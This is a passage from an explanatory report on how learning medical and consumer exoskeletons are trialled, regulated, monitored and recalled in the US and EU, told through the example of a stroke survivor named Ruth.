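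The Myosuit group used their suits 2.7 times a week on average, mostly for walking by themselves. Their usability score fell from 64 out of 100 after training to 56 after six weeks at home, and both scores are below the 68 that counts as acceptable. By then 13 of 15 people were dissatisfied with the suit's comfort and 12 with its ease of use. Two others had dropped out because of pain. An earlier study of the same suit found an average usability score of 75, but its participants had bought their own. People who expect to dislike a suit don't buy one, so buyers may be more enthusiastic from the start.

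*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* reports that in one trial of walking practice for stroke patients, 21.6% of the exoskeleton group dropped out, mainly because of fatigue or because they asked to stop. Long set-up times and discomfort also put people off. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton in 24 people with spinal cord injuries, recorded at every session how long it took to put the device on and take it off. Ruth could time this herself before buying one, since a device that takes 20 minutes to put on would be impractical for short walks, such as a trip to the postbox.

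Prosthesis users can reach a much clearer verdict. In *Laboratory- and community-based health outcomes in people with transtibial amputation*, people with below-knee amputations compared two kinds of unpowered foot. In the final interview, 17 of 19 preferred the same foot, and the other two participants had no preference. But their answers depended on the activity. Eighteen preferred the more popular foot for walking quickly, while most had no preference when getting up from a chair. So a test of a powered leg or an exoskeleton should include the activities its user cares about, few of which can be tested on a treadmill.

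Ruth could borrow her exoskeleton for a month before deciding, with no target for how often to wear it, as in the Myosuit trial. The device can log the minutes she walks more reliably than she can remember them. But she should note why she left it off, because the log would show zero minutes whether her shin was sore, the battery was flat or her husband was away for the week.

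## Who oversees a device that changes after it is sold?

After a month at home with an exoskeleton, Ruth can see how it behaves now, but not how it will behave after it has learned for another year. Regulators have the same problem, because they do most of their checks before anyone has worn the device for long.

### The American rules

In the United States, a medical powered leg exoskeleton is a class II device, the middle of three risk classes, and Ruth needs a prescription to get one. When FDA (2015) added them to the federal rules, it attached "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device in addition to the general ones.

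The regulation, 21 CFR 890.3480 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires makers to analyse the software's hazards and verify that it works. They must test the device on people under the proposed conditions of use, record any adverse events, and consider how much supervision users need and what terrain they will cross. They must also train the clinician, the user and the companion to use every safety feature. The instructions must cover every mode and control and explain how to program the device.

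None of these controls deals specifically with software that learns.

Most new exoskeletons reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Powered prostheses fall into other categories. eCFR's *Physical Medicine Prosthetic Devices* puts prosthetic components, such as a knee or foot, in class I, the lowest, and makers can generally sell these without FDA review. It puts arms that power several joints at once, and preassembled artificial legs, in class II. A prosthetic ankle that learns may therefore get much less scrutiny before sale than an ankle exoskeleton that learns, even if both push equally hard.

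### Approving changes in advance

The FDA took 212 days to clear an upgraded Atalante X in 2025, according to *K250904 Atalante X*, a copy of the agency's data. If every update needed a review that long, a maker that improves its software every few months would hardly ever have its latest version on sale.

In 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA officials explained in a 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that plans are optional.

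FDA's current advice on plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows. The last column is a hypothetical plan for Ruth's exoskeleton.

| Part | Contents | Ruth's exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and how often it may happen | Software may move the peak push between 8 and 12 newton-metres, by at most 0.5 a day |
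| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with pass marks, and update procedures | A new setting must keep her foot clearance and knee angle within limits on strides the software did not learn from |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | A stronger push may lift her foot higher but bend her knee backwards |

The description should also state whether each change is automatic or manual, and whether it is global or local. Software makes an automatic change by itself, while a manual change involves a person's review or decision. A global change is the same on every device, while a local one differs between clinics or patients. Ruth's exoskeleton makes automatic, local changes. The maker should specify which conditions justify local changes. The FDA acknowledges that automatic changes add complexity and suggests "boundaries or guardrails"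 on what the software may do.

In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the maker makes the change. The example closest to Ruth's case is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains the software for patients with one condition at particular sites, but even then a healthcare provider enters the settings. If the maker has to depart from its protocol, for instance by judging the software against a different reference standard, the maker needs to file a new submission.

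The protocol should compare each new version with both the last version and the original, which helps to catch small changes that add up.

It is less clear how to test a change made for one person. Test data should normally come from several sites and represent everyone the device is for, but a setting for Ruth only has to suit her. A maker could test the learning procedure on many people, including at the extremes of the permitted range. Ruth's device could then check each new setting on a few of her strides before keeping it.

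### Retuning or modification?

Ruth's exoskeleton needs a plan only if its retuning counts as modifying the device, and the exoskeleton regulation doesn't define when it does. Clinicians already adjust these machines without asking the FDA. AccessGUDID's *Device*, a federal product record, describes the Atalante X as "meant to be highly adjustable". If software makes the same kind of adjustment, within a range that the maker has tested and the FDA has reviewed, the adjustment most naturally counts as ordinary operation. The FDA has cleared a device that adjusts itself this way.

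A controller like Song and Kang's, which rewrites part of its own neural network, is a harder case. The FDA's guidance covers AI models that software modifies automatically, but a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. A maker could argue that a fixed torque cap prevents the rewriting from significantly affecting safety. It would also need to show that the timing stays safe, because a push of 12 newton-metres can be within the cap and still trip Ruth if it comes at the wrong moment.

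| Change | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| Ruth, her clinician or the software picks a push within the tested range | Ordinary operation |
| The software rewrites its own network as she walks | Depends on whether this could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The maker retrains the network on more stroke survivors and updates every device | A modification, which a plan could cover |
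| The maker raises the torque cap beyond the tested range | A modification, probably with a new submission |
| The maker offers the device for another condition | Usually a new submission |

These are interpretations of the rules, not FDA decisions, and the agency encourages makers to discuss automatic updates with it before they apply.

The last row is based on the FDA's view that it can rarely judge a new use in advance. The Atalante X upgrade included a new use, because the clearance extended the device to people with high-level spinal cord injuries or multiple sclerosis (Wandercraft, 2025). The company had no authorised change plan, and a plan probably wouldn't have spared it a review of the new use.

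### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation generally requires the maker of a powered exoskeleton for patients to get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices. The maker must also monitor the device after sale and take significant changes back to the notified body.

The regulation may soon change, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify it. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. If so, an outsider would no longer have to re-examine a learning device on a set date, so regulators would depend more on monitoring to catch one that has changed for the worse.

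Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the warning may still be right. The existing regulation still applies as of early December 2026, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote on the revision this month.

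The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based safety components of products, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, which includes being able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 43 resembles the American change plan in that changes to a learning system don't require a new assessment if the maker defined them in advance.

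The Act's oversight duties suit a clinic better than a home. A clinic that uses a high-risk system must assign a competent person to oversee it, but someone using AI for private purposes has no such duty. At home, Ruth may be the only person watching what her exoskeleton does.

The AI Act's oversight duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties for AI built into medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission may limit some of these duties where medical-device law gives equivalent protection. The proposed revision of that law would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so the duties could change again before they take effect.

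The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software counts only if its intended purpose, which the maker determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. A stumble detector clearly would count, but software that only assists users or optimises performance would not. A maker might describe the software that tunes Ruth's push as performance optimisation, even though a badly timed push could make her fall. White & Case reads the exclusion as covering software whose failure creates no health or safety risk, so her tuning software would probably still count as a safety component.

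### Exoskeletons for hikers

Companies such as Hypershell sell motorised hip exoskeletons to hikers and other healthy walkers. These can work much like medical exoskeletons, but the law that applies depends largely on what the maker says they are for. The American exoskeleton regulation covers only devices for "paralyzed or weakened limbs for medical purposes".

The wider legal definition of a medical device includes products intended to affect "any function of the body", such as walking, so the FDA could argue that a hiking exoskeleton is one. But the FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, and a maker that avoids medical claims may hope to qualify, though it is debatable whether a motor that can trip its wearer is low-risk. Some consumer companies do seek clearance for their exoskeletons as medical devices, and the FDA lists Samsung among the makers with a cleared one.

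Under American consumer law, no agency has to review a hiking exoskeleton before sale. The maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to sell only safe products, analyse the risks and report serious accidents. Where relevant, their safety assessment must consider how the product learns and changes.

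A motorised exoskeleton may also count as machinery in the EU. AI in machinery remains largely outside the AI Act, and the Commission will write specific rules for it later, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A hiking exoskeleton that learns could therefore go on sale before those rules exist.

All this matters more because healthy hikers aren't the only people who buy these devices. Ruth could order one without a prescription, a fitting or a trained companion, and the maker may never have tested it on anyone with a weak leg. Requiring medical review for every hiking exoskeleton would protect her, but it would also raise prices, perhaps beyond what she could afford. A reasonable minimum would be a low fixed torque cap, a button that restores the factory settings, and a clear statement of who took part in the tests.

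### Who would notice a bad adaptation?

Suppose Ruth's exoskeleton gradually changes over three months until it pushes too late in her stride and she begins to trip. She may blame her leg. Her clinician could spot the late push in a minute, but might see her only twice a year.

Even a maker with data from every device could miss the problem by looking only at averages. Suppose 1,000 exoskeletons each record two stumbles a month, and bad adaptation raises this to 12 on ten of them. The overall average rises only from 2 to 2.1. Comparing each device with its own past would reveal the problem, because ten devices would show a sixfold increase.

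Regulators usually find out last, because they depend on reports. American makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but home users don't. In the EU, makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. These deadlines don't help if nobody connects Ruth's fall with her exoskeleton.

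A report may not reveal the cause either. Of the 17 exoskeleton reports in the FDA database described earlier, one is labeled "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings", four are labeled "Insufficient Information", and none has a label that mentions software. If bad adaptation had caused one of these injuries, the database might well not show it.

In nonbinding guidance, the FDA asks makers with a change plan to consider how they will track adverse events for different updates, detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and return devices to an earlier version. It also asks them to consider whether they will share monitoring results with users.

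### The Wandercraft recall

In April 2025 Wandercraft began a recall of the Atalante X because the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), posted that May, lists three affected devices in Pennsylvania and New York. The company promised better training and instructions by 1 May rather than taking the devices back. Until then, a certified operator had to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout each session.

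Wandercraft sent French clinics an *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) about an incident in which staff were using its exoskeleton with a mobile patient lift. The patient was not injured, but Wandercraft warned that the incident could have led to a complete fall. It also reminded clinics of their duty to report incidents.

The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", a finding it can revise until the recall ends. The finding may well be right, and nothing in either document suggests that the software had adapted badly. But the same finding would be harder to trust for a device that learns. If Ruth fell, the cause might be a change her exoskeleton had made to its timing the week before, or a strap she had fastened badly. Without a record of the settings, an investigator could easily mistake one cause for the other.

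Learning also makes it harder to decide which devices to recall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iBOT PMD* (2025) identifies the affected powered wheelchairs by their software version, 01.05.24. This works well when every copy of a version behaves the same way. But two exoskeletons with the same version of a learning algorithm may have very different settings after a year, and only one may be dangerous. The maker would have to search the devices' logs for the dangerous pattern or recall them all.

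### Who should see the logs?

Ruth's exoskeleton could keep a short log, with one line a day recording the software version, the main settings, any stumbles or emergency stops, and whether the algorithm, Ruth, her clinician or the maker had changed anything. Her clinician could then see that the tripping began a week after the push moved later.

Makers have good reasons to be careful about access. A user who can change every setting might choose one that breaks a bone, and each new connection may give attackers another way in. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, or when Ruth leaves her house. People may misread them too. If the log shows a change the day before a fall, Ruth may blame the change when she slipped on wet leaves.

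The danger of broken bones is a reason to restrict who can change the exoskeleton's settings, but not who can read them. The exoskeleton could export its log through a cable that can't carry commands back, which would also give a remote attacker little to exploit. Ruth should decide who else gets a copy, since her husband or an insurer might want to know how often she goes out. A clinician can help her interpret the log correctly. Trade secrets are a reason to withhold the algorithm's code, but hardly a reason to withhold how strongly the device pushes on her leg.

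The EU's Data Act already lets people obtain the data that their connected products generate and share it with others, with exceptions for trade secrets and serious risks to safety. It generally covers sensor readings but not information that a company derives from them through substantial further processing. Ruth might therefore get a year of ankle angles but not the settings that the software learned from them, even though the settings would be much more useful to her clinician. Amendments to the Act are still being negotiated, according to White & Case.

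Wherever Ruth lives, the maker should do most of the monitoring, since only the maker can compare thousands of devices. But the maker benefits if an accident is found to be the user's fault. So after a fall, the exoskeleton should save its log from the previous few months in a copy that neither Ruth nor the maker can alter. If they disagree about what happened, an independent engineer can read it.
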